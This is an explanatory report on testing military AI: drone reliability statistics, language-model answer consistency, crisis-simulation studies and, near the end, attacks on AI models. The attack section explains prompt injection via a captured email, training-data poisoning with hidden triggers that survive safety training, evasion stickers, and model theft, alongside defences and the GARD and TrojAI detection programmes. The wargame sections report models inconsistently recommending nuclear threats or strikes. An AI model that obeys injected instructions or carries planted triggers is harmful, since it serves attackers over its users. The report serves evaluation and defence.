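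The system must also stay the same. If a system were updated every 90 days, as Maven is, and each version needed a full set of failure-free trials, testers would have to complete more than three trials a day to show 99 per cent reliability before the next version arrived, and 33 a day to show 99.9 per cent. Testers needn't discard all the old results after a trivial change, such as a new button colour. But retraining can alter a model's answers to pictures unrelated to the reason for retraining, so they cannot simply carry the old results over. The Department of Defense therefore wants programmes to keep test data from a system's whole history, and says that reliability will need new measures. Its traditional measure, the average time between failures, suits parts that wear out, and software doesn't wear out.

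The formula is still useful because it sets a minimum amount of testing. Forty flights alone cannot show that any system is 99 per cent reliable. But the formula does not show how much testing is enough, because 3,000 flights in the wrong conditions may provide less evidence than 100 well-chosen ones.

### Making the trials count for more

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trials. The US Army's test command has digital models of its vehicle ranges. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, that they can run far more tests in these models than on the ground, including in weather that the range doesn't have that day (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2025). For AI, a Pentagon science board has recommended simulating thousands of cases and then checking a selection of extreme ones in the real world.

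A simulated flight counts as evidence only if the drone would have behaved the same way in a real one. The army can check this by flying, say, 50 real missions and simulating the same 50. The drone should fail on the same missions in both, not just the same number of times. If it fails on two real flights over wet roads and on two simulated ones over forest, the simulation gives the right average for the wrong reasons, and its other results may be misleading. The Department of Defense warns that a model can be sensitive to details people would never notice, so a simulation may look realistic to its builders but lack something the model depends on. Timing errors can have the same effect. The department advises running the system's actual software in the simulation, which the government can do only if its contract includes the rights. Live tests also cannot validate a simulation of conditions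 in which nobody has flown, such as a dense enemy air defence, which are often the conditions testers most want to simulate.

Testers can also reduce the number of flights by choosing conditions carefully. Suppose the army cares about four kinds of terrain, three of weather, two times of day, three altitudes and five degrees of camouflage. That makes 360 combinations, and 299 flights in each would come to 107,640. If most failures arise from one or two conditions together, testers can instead make sure that every pair of conditions occurs at least once. This takes at least 20 flights, because five degrees of camouflage and four terrains make 20 pairs, and a good plan needs few more. Such a plan is useful for finding faults, though it may miss a failure that occurs only in snow, at dusk and under heavy camouflage. One flight per pair is also too few to estimate how reliable the drone is in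 those conditions. Testers can check training data in the same way, by listing the combinations that occur in service but not in the training set. The Department of Defense treats this kind of measure as a subject of current research.

Another approach is to use an out-of-distribution detector, which compares each incoming picture with the training data and flags any that look too different. Suppose 200 pictures in 10,000 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 180 unfamiliar pictures and 490 familiar ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be false, and analysts may start to ignore them. The detector will also miss mistakes on familiar objects, such as the crane truck that the consistent drone always misidentified as a missile launcher.

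A system can act on such warnings without waiting for a person. In what the Department of Defense calls run-time assurance, engineers pair the machine-learning model with a simpler, more dependable one, and a decision module switches to the simpler model when its checks indicate that the first is unsafe to use. NVIDIA prefers this kind of design for self-driving cars. The module might check whether the input lies outside the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the answer. Testers then also have to test that the module switches at the right moments, that the switch doesn't disrupt the controls, and that the simpler model can handle the hard cases it takes over. If a person is the backup, testers also have to test whether that person is alert enough to take over.

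A module that catches the main model's failures reduces the testing needed only if testers can cause realistic failures on purpose, by blinding the camera or feeding the model bad pictures in a simulator. Suppose the main model fails on one flight in 100. A module that catches 95 per cent of those failures, with a backup that never fails, would reduce the failure rate to one flight in 2,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the module catches at least that share, testers need to see it catch 59 failures without missing one. If they wait for failures to occur in ordinary flights, that takes about 5,900 flights, nearly as many as they would need to show the one-in-2,000 rate directly.

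After an update, the simplest useful test is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and study the differences. Suppose that on 2,000 photographs the new version corrects 60 of the old one's mistakes and makes 20 new ones. It makes 40 fewer mistakes overall, but if all 20 new ones involve ambulances, the army may prefer the old version. Engineers also have to avoid reusing one test set indefinitely. If they adjust the model until it passes the same 2,000 photographs, those photographs have in effect become training data, and the score no longer shows how the model would do on new ones. A fair retest combines old cases, to catch lost abilities, with new ones collected in service.

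### Can mathematics replace some of the tests?

A proof could cover inputs that nobody has tested. Engineers can already prove that small networks cannot produce certain dangerous outputs. The Department of Defense cites a tool called Neurify, which verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, the simple computing units that make up a network. Language models are orders of magnitude larger, and the department describes testing of generative AI as still in its infancy.

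DARPA set up the Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme to address this problem. On the programme page, *AIQ Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, the agency complains that people now evaluate AI with quizzes, although there is no reason to believe a model would give the same answers even if the questions were simply reworded. DARPA wants to know when a result on tested questions guarantees something about untested ones. It hypothesises that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can provide such guarantees.

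DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the work into three levels. At the level of specific problems, researchers try to predict a model's performance on questions close to those it has already answered. At the level of classes of problems, they try to predict its performance on a whole class, such as logical reasoning, perhaps by working out which underlying skills the class combines. At the hardest level, they start with a class of problems and try to predict which model design will handle it best, ideally before anyone trains such a model.

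One tool the agency suggests, Lipschitz continuity, shows what a guarantee might look like. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple, L, of the change in its input. Suppose a model labels a vehicle military because its "military" score exceeds its "civilian" score by 0.6, and mathematicians have proved that this gap has an L of 2. Then no change to the picture smaller than 0.3, on whatever scale they measure changes, can reverse the label, so a single test covers every picture within that distance. If L is 2,000, however, the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.0003, which may be too small to be of practical use. The guarantee also doesn't show that the label is correct, because it applies equally to wrong labels.

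The programme has two phases of 18 months. Some teams develop the theory and others test it on open models such as Llama, by hiding part of the data and checking the theory's predictions against it. For specific problems, the target is a prediction within 5 per cent of the measured value. That would be an advance for many purposes, but it is a loose standard for a weapon. If the theory predicts 99 per cent accuracy and the model achieves 94.3, the prediction meets the target, although the model makes about six times as many errors as predicted. The software company Kitware won a $3.7 million contract to lead the programme's testing and build an evaluation toolkit, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

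DARPA told applicants to plan for a start on 15 January 2025, and on that schedule the first phase would have ended in July 2026. Patrick Shafto, the programme manager, gave a conference talk on its first year. The abstract, in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, mentions "promising avenues forward" but contains no theorem, prediction score or guarantee. Shafto also writes that people have essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how a model will perform in deployment. For now, AIQ gives an army no reason to run fewer flight tests.

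### Does policy support continuous testing?

GAO's December 2025 audit covered weapons in general, but AI systems also need the practices it looked for. The audit compared Pentagon policy with what leading companies do: involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, get regular feedback from users, and use digital twins (working computer models of a product) and digital threads (linked records of its design and test data). GAO found that Pentagon policy reflected these practices mainly for software programmes and urgent purchases, and largely did not for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending.

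Officials from nearly half of the eight weapon programmes that GAO examined said they had not asked testers for advice when they wrote their acquisition strategies, the plans that determine what the contractor must deliver. The research office that published the AI guidebook also promotes a scheme called "Test and Evaluation as a Continuum", under which testing would begin once someone identifies a need and continue throughout a system's life. GAO reported that the scheme was neither in policy nor in general use. GAO concentrated on policy because programmes have to follow it, while guidance on testing is generally optional. Because the guidebook is guidance, programme managers may be free to skip most of its advice.

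GAO made 13 recommendations. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, but these counts overstate how far it agreed. The Air Force accepted all three addressed to it but argued that its existing policy already met two of them. GAO disagreed. The Pentagon's research and operational test offices said they could not require programmes to consult testers on acquisition strategy until the acquisition office changed its own rules, which that office agreed to do. The Navy said it would wait for the same changes. The Navy rejected the recommendation that test plans include formal agreements on continuous feedback from users, saying its policy already directed programmes to work with fleet operators. GAO replied that choosing test conditions together is not the same as getting users' views throughout a test, which seems right.

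The department also objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO said it had not meant to, and its own account supports the testers. Programmes often begin with optimistic assumptions, and a late test reveals the problem but does not cause it. Both sides can therefore want speed but disagree about testing. In November 2025 the defence secretary ordered the department to modernise its test facilities, streamline test requirements and reduce oversight of testing. Some months earlier, he had ordered staff cuts in the office that oversees operational tests. The November order came too late for GAO to assess. Fewer reviews could help if they free testers to work alongside developers, but they could also leave a programme with the same late test and fewer people to check it.

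Access to the contractor's data may matter more than either. Air Force testers told GAO that they depend on acquisition officials to obtain models and data through the contract, and that this had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. An AI model on Maven's 90-day cycle would go through four versions in that time.

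## How is the consistency of language models measured?

A language model may answer the same question differently at different times, unlike a recognition model that has not been changed. A single test run cannot reveal this variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents nevertheless typically give one accuracy figure from one run. To measure consistency, testers have to repeat the question, and what they learn depends on what they change between repetitions.

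Take again the staff officer who asks a model whether an opponent's dispersing aircraft are preparing to attack.

| Kind of consistency | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | Nothing that the user controls | The officer sends the identical question ten times |
| Rewording | The words but not the meaning | "Are they preparing to attack?" becomes "Is this preparation for an attack?" |
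| Changed setting | The circumstances of the task | The same radar picture comes with a deadline, or with a report missing |
| Update | The model, or the computers that run it | The officer asks again after the vendor releases a new version |

A language model should give the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Consistency is harder to judge when the setting changes, because some changes should affect the answer. For example, a commander with an hour to decide may be right to act differently from one with a week. A different answer after a model update may also be an improvement.

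### Why answers vary, even at temperature zero

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is:

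pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose only "yes" and "no" are plausible, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 69 and 31 per cent, and lowering it to 0.2 changes them to 88 and 12. At zero the software always picks the more likely token, so in theory the answer should never change, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains.

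In practice, a model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The order of the additions inside a model depends on how the server divides up its work, and servers save time by processing many users' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports a finding by researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that this grouping is often the reason answers differ at temperature zero. Other people's requests can therefore affect the answer a user gets. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied, and every later token depends on the ones before it. At higher temperatures, they also shift each token's odds of being picked. *Beyond Reproducibility*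 (2026) measured this effect on several models and chips, and found it negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem", though the fixes slow the servers down. An agency that runs a model on its own machines could accept the slowdown, but one that rents a vendor's service often has no control over the hardware, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out.

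Even if its answers were exactly repeatable, the model would still be sensitive to wording. Different words produce different scores, so a model that always answers "yes" to one version of a question may always answer "no" to another. A temperature of zero can also hide uncertainty. If "yes" has a probability of 51 per cent, every run will produce "yes", and the officer will never learn that "no" was almost as likely, which ten runs at an ordinary temperature would show.

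Vendors also add variation when they retrain a model or change the standing instructions it receives with every request. Even if the model is unchanged, a new chip, driver or software library can alter its arithmetic, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). Testers have to run each version several times to find out what an update has changed. In the 60–40 example, two answers from the same model differ 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a tester who asked each version once could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update. There seem to be few public measurements of how vendors' updates affect answers to military questions.

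### Three ways to count success

Suppose testers run every task k times, and an agent succeeds at a given task with probability p on each run. They can then report three different numbers, each averaged over all the tasks:

- average success, which is p
- success in at least one of k runs, written pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- success in all k runs, written pass^k, which is pᵏ

Two hypothetical agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at each task on any attempt. Agent B always completes the same 90 tasks and always fails the other 10.

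| Measure, with eight runs of each task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Success in at least one run | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Success in all eight runs | 43% | 90% |

A developer can make agent A look nearly perfect by reporting only the middle row. But if a unit gave it the same 100 tasks every day for eight days, the agent would fail at least once on about 57 of them.

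A commander should usually prefer agent B. Staff can run it through the tasks once to find the ten it can't do, and the commander can give those to people. Agent A also fails about ten tasks in one run, but reassigning them achieves little because it will fail on others tomorrow. Staff would have to check all 100 tasks every day.

This advantage depends on recognising the bad tasks in advance. Real tasks are rarely exact copies of the test tasks, so staff need to know what kind of task agent B fails on, such as any with a handwritten map, rather than just which test tasks it failed. An opponent who discovers the weakness can also exploit it. Agent A is the better choice when staff can easily repeat a task and compare the answers, as with the inconsistent drone, where a majority vote removed most of the errors. Voting does not help if the agent has already sent an order or deleted a file.

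Eight runs are enough to tell these two agents apart across 100 tasks, but too few to certify either agent on a single task. Showing 90 per cent reliability takes 29 straight successes, according to the trial-count formula.

### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers who want refunds or new bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the others contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed details such as date formats.

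| Group | What the 12 metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
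| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm the violations could do |

The measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with only five runs per task it would average about 0.2, because five runs cannot split evenly.

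Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even recent models often failed at tasks that they had completed in another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools and changed formats, yet several lost accuracy on GAIA when the instructions were reworded. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task.

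On these measures, reliability has not kept up with capability. Agents may still have become more dependable in the everyday sense, because the team designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. Suppose an old agent always completes 50 tasks, always fails 40 and succeeds half the time on the last 10. Its successor always completes 80, always fails 10 and also succeeds half the time on the last 10. Both score 0.9 for consistency of outcomes, although a unit can now depend on the agent for 80 tasks instead of 50. Most models were also close to the maximum for coping with broken tools and changed formats, so those scores could hardly rise. Consistency of outcomes had plenty of room to improve, so its failure to keep up with capability is harder to dismiss.

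Neither benchmark involves military work. The team set the temperature to zero wherever the vendor allowed it, so these agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should be required to be. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be useful to someone who checks its work, but it shouldn't work alone.

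### Language models in simulated crises

The first studies to run language models through simulated military crises used models that are now long out of date. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used eight copies of a model to run eight invented countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each, and scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

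GPT-3.5 escalated most among the models with safety training. In a scenario with no initial conflict, its average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs the score rose by more than half in one turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in these jumps. About 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

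*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) measures consistency when models answer in their own words. The researchers asked five models to advise the American president in a Taiwan Strait crisis and collected 20 answers in each simulation. They used software to score how much each pair of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. In trials of the measure, swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning gave 0.37, so they treated 0.25 as the threshold for a difference in substance. All five models gave answers that differed in substance.

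One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 for inconsistency. The first answer recommended withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended spending $200 million on automated defence systems and letting crews use flares and sound cannon. Both also involved the United Nations and avoided lethal force, so a high score means that two plans differ, but not that either would start a war.

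According to the paper's abstract, rewording a prompt can cause more inconsistency than random sampling, but the detailed results support a weaker claim. When the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and set the temperature to zero, answers varied less than they did across repeated runs at a temperature of 1. For most models, they varied about as much as across repeated runs at 0.2. Answers varied more when the researchers changed the crisis, the adviser's role or the country it advised.

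*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a far larger scale. The team, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, ran 9,514 prompts based on 151 scenarios five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a real nuclear-armed state and chooses between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them.

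| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five answers agree | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

A model can be fairly consistent and still have an agreement rate of 43 per cent. If it gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five answers would agree on only about 44 per cent of prompts. The last column is more worrying, because on almost a quarter of prompts the adviser recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Nearly all of these nuclear answers were threats, since every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its responses. The researchers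 also shuffled the order of the options for each run. They found only a slight bias towards particular positions, but that could still change a close decision.

Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The average share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. When added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the share rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

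A deadline can have a much larger effect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline (apparently one of six) and in every game with one (apparently eight of eight). It also reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation replaced its choice with a more extreme one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

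Real crises also involve missing and conflicting reports. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decisions, withholds some information or adds false intelligence that contradicts the rest. Models coped with small gaps, but the quality of their decisions dropped sharply when the gaps were larger. They generally based their decisions on the simplest facts they had instead of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification. Heavily contradictory intelligence badly affected every model tested.

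### How much do the simulations show?

These crises are artificial. A real adviser can ask for more information or suggest a private message to the other side, but a model choosing from a fixed list of options cannot. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation responses, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes simulation as possibly the best tool available before a system enters service, and suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of five, a 2 per cent failure rate in simulation becomes an estimate of 10 per cent in service. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgement, and no factor can account for a failure that never occurs in the simulation.

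Good evidence supports the objection that prompts drive the results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, the same model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Neither figure can be taken as the model's general tendency to start a nuclear war. Language alone can make a large difference. Across two scenarios, three Claude models launched 52 times in 180 runs in English and five times in 180 runs in Japanese.

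But this objection doesn't make the models safer as advisers, because officers also write prompts and won't know which phrase changed the answer. A headquarters could require one standard prompt, which would reduce the differences between the answers officers get, but any bias caused by its wording would then affect the whole staff.

Human players also vary, and nobody knows whether they vary less than models. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so starkly that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a US–China wargame and found agreement on about half of 21 possible actions. It compared typical choices, so it does not show how often an expert would choose differently if he played again. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes systematic comparisons of this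 kind as scarce, and its own human players were business students, not officers. A useful experiment would give officers the same scenarios twice, a few weeks apart, and compare how often their answers changed with how often a model's did. Even if the rates were equal, the effects could differ. Officers who disagree in a meeting can discuss their disagreement, but two who consult the same model separately may never discover that it gave them opposite advice.

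### Consistently wrong

If a question has one right answer and a model gives two, at least one is wrong, so inconsistency is evidence of a problem. But a model can also be consistently wrong, like the drone that always mislabelled the crane truck. A server that repeats its arithmetic exactly will also repeat the model's mistakes, and an agent that fails every task in every run gets a perfect score for consistency of outcomes.

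Consistency scores are less likely to mislead testers who report them together with accuracy, as pass^k does. This works for refunds and file searches, where someone can check the answer. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare against, so they could not tell whether the more consistent models gave better advice. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in the escalation scenarios, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

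## How are AI systems attacked, and how well do defences hold?

If a model repeats a mistake, an opponent who finds it once can exploit it again. In laboratories, researchers have fooled, corrupted and copied many kinds of models. Defenders can often stop an attack they have prepared for, but an attacker who studies the defence can often get round it. Mathematically proven guarantees cover only small changes to an input. There is almost no public information about how well these attacks would work in a war.

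### What the attacker touches

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current vocabulary for these attacks, which include evasion, data poisoning, breaches of privacy and abuse. It classifies them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST covers both predictive AI, such as a vehicle recogniser, and generative AI, such as a chatbot (HSToday, *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*). A simpler way to group the main attacks is by what the attacker needs to access.

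| What the attacker touches | Attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Evasion | A crew sticks a printed pattern on its truck, and the drone labels the truck civilian |
| The training data | Poisoning | An opponent slips altered photographs into the collection from which the drone's model will learn |
| The model | Theft | An opponent copies the weights, or questions the model until it can train an imitation |
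| The text an agent reads | Prompt injection | A captured email contains an instruction, and a staff officer's AI agent carries it out |

DARPA (2019) described the best-known example of evasion, in which researchers altered a stop sign so that a person would still read it correctly but a self-driving car's model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Matt Turek, a DARPA official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), said that a purpose-made sticker might make a model miss an object, or mistake a tank for a school bus.

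Poisoning takes place before the system enters service. Some attackers only want to make the model less accurate, but others plant a hidden trigger, like the yellow square in the drone example. The trigger can be an ordinary object. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a hypothetical model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An opponent who had corrupted the model could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

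An attacker may need to corrupt very little of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on language models, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which three of four kinds of attack survived later safety training when 0.1 per cent of the training text was poisoned. The simplest attack, which made the model useless on command, needed only 0.001 per cent. That is still about ten million words in a collection of a trillion, though an attacker could spread them across many web pages. An attacker who can edit the model's weights needs no access to the training data. They could download a free public model, add a trigger, and upload it again under a similar name.

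Stealing a model gives the thief the benefit of the government's investment and makes other attacks easier. An attacker with a full copy, which researchers call white-box access, can privately test thousands of stickers meant to fool it and take only the best one to the battlefield. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see the answers but not the weights, so each test risks exposing the attack. Carefully chosen queries can also reveal parts of the training data, which may be secret.

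Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of tokens. If it is given a captured letter that contains an order, it may treat that order as part of its instructions. A model that only writes summaries may then produce a misleading one. An agent that can also send files or change records could do more harm before anyone reads its work.

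### Evasion as a search

Mathematically, the attacker looks for the small change that most increases the model's error:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, written as a list of numbers, y is its correct label and f is the model. The attacker adds a change δ, whose size ‖δ‖ may not exceed the limit ε. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Engineers train the model by adjusting its weights to reduce L on a fixed set of pictures, while an attacker attempting evasion leaves the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase L.

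A toy model shows how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and labels the vehicle military if the total is above zero and civilian otherwise. A certain truck scores 0.6. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers it by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, so the truck now scores −0.4 and is labelled civilian. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01. A model that copes well with dust and camera noise can therefore still be easy to fool on purpose.

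### Training on attacks

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model while they train it. With θ standing for the model's weights, they solve:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

For each picture, the software searches for the most harmful change within the limit, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the changed picture correctly. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computing. The model also tends to lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

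The protection mostly covers changes like those used in training. A model that has learned to ignore faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker in one corner. The software may also have missed the most harmful change, so a model that withstands the attacks it was trained on may fail against an opponent who searches more thoroughly.

### What a proof can guarantee

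Certified robustness means a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common label. No change smaller than the following radius can then change that label:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The symbol σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The model gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability pA, and the runner-up with probability pB. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a probability into a position on a bell curve. Since 90 per cent of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1:

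r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula measures distance by squaring the change to each number in the picture, adding the squares and taking the square root.

It works because a change of size d shifts the distribution of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this cuts the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). In the example, both reach 50 per cent when d is 0.64. For larger changes, the proof cannot rule out a different label winning.

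More noise does not always increase the radius, because it also makes the model less certain. If σ rises to 1 but pA falls to 0.7 and pB rises to 0.3, the radius shrinks to about 0.52. The defender also has to estimate the probabilities by running the model many times, and the trial-count formula from flight testing applies. If 299 noisy copies out of 299 get the same label, the defender can claim with 95 per cent confidence that pA is at least 0.99, which gives a radius of about 1.16 when σ is 0.5. With 2,995 out of 2,995, the radius is about 1.55, which is a third larger for ten times the computing. A drone has to repeat this work for every picture.

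A radius of 0.64 also covers only small changes to a picture. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, so a change of 0.64 spread evenly alters each one by about 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A sticker that covers 1 per cent of the picture and changes the numbers there by 0.5 each produces a change of about 19, some 30 times the radius. The proof therefore does not cover the sticker, or fog, a coat of paint or a truck parked at a new angle, all of which change a picture by far more than the radius. It also applies to only one picture at a time and, like the Lipschitz guarantee, holds even when the label is wrong.

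### GARD and general defences

DARPA began the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences stopped only particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, build defences against broad classes of attack, and test those defences in realistic scenarios rather than with simplistic measures.

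Its best-documented products are testing tools. Armory is a software testbed where researchers test a defence against known attacks, then vary the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021). It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that covers evasion, poisoning and model theft. The APRICOT dataset lets researchers compare how well physical patches fool object detectors in the real world. Google Research contributed sample defences, called "test dummies", that represent common approaches.

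The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, and that the CDAO had received some of the tools. The claim about the defences is hard to judge because DefenseScoop reports no figures to support it, and even the best available defence can fail often. Other teams can use Armory to repeat tests and check such claims. A good score shows that a defence resists attacks researchers already know, which is useful evidence, but an opponent may well use a new one.

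### TrojAI and hidden triggers

IARPA published far more about its own programme, Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), which started in 2020 and produced its final report in January 2026. A trojan here is a hidden trigger and the behaviour it sets off. IARPA wanted software that could inspect a finished model and estimate whether it contained a trojan, since organisations that get models from others often cannot inspect the training data. From 2022 the programme also worked on removing trojans.

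For each round of tests, the evaluators trained a large set of models, some clean and some with trojans. They released part of the set so that research teams could build detectors. NIST kept the rest on its own computers and ran each team's detector there, so the teams could not study the test models. It also held back another set to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test. In later rounds the evaluators released fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one with a trojan.

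Reese and colleagues describe two main ways of finding a trojan. Weight analysis checks the model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are clean ones for comparison. Trigger inversion uses the search behind evasion attacks to find one small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer, since a model with a trojan should have an unusually effective one. It takes much more computing than weight analysis but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

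The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Models inspected | Round | Best AUC from trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Text classifiers for positive or negative opinions | March 2021 | 0.95 |
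| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
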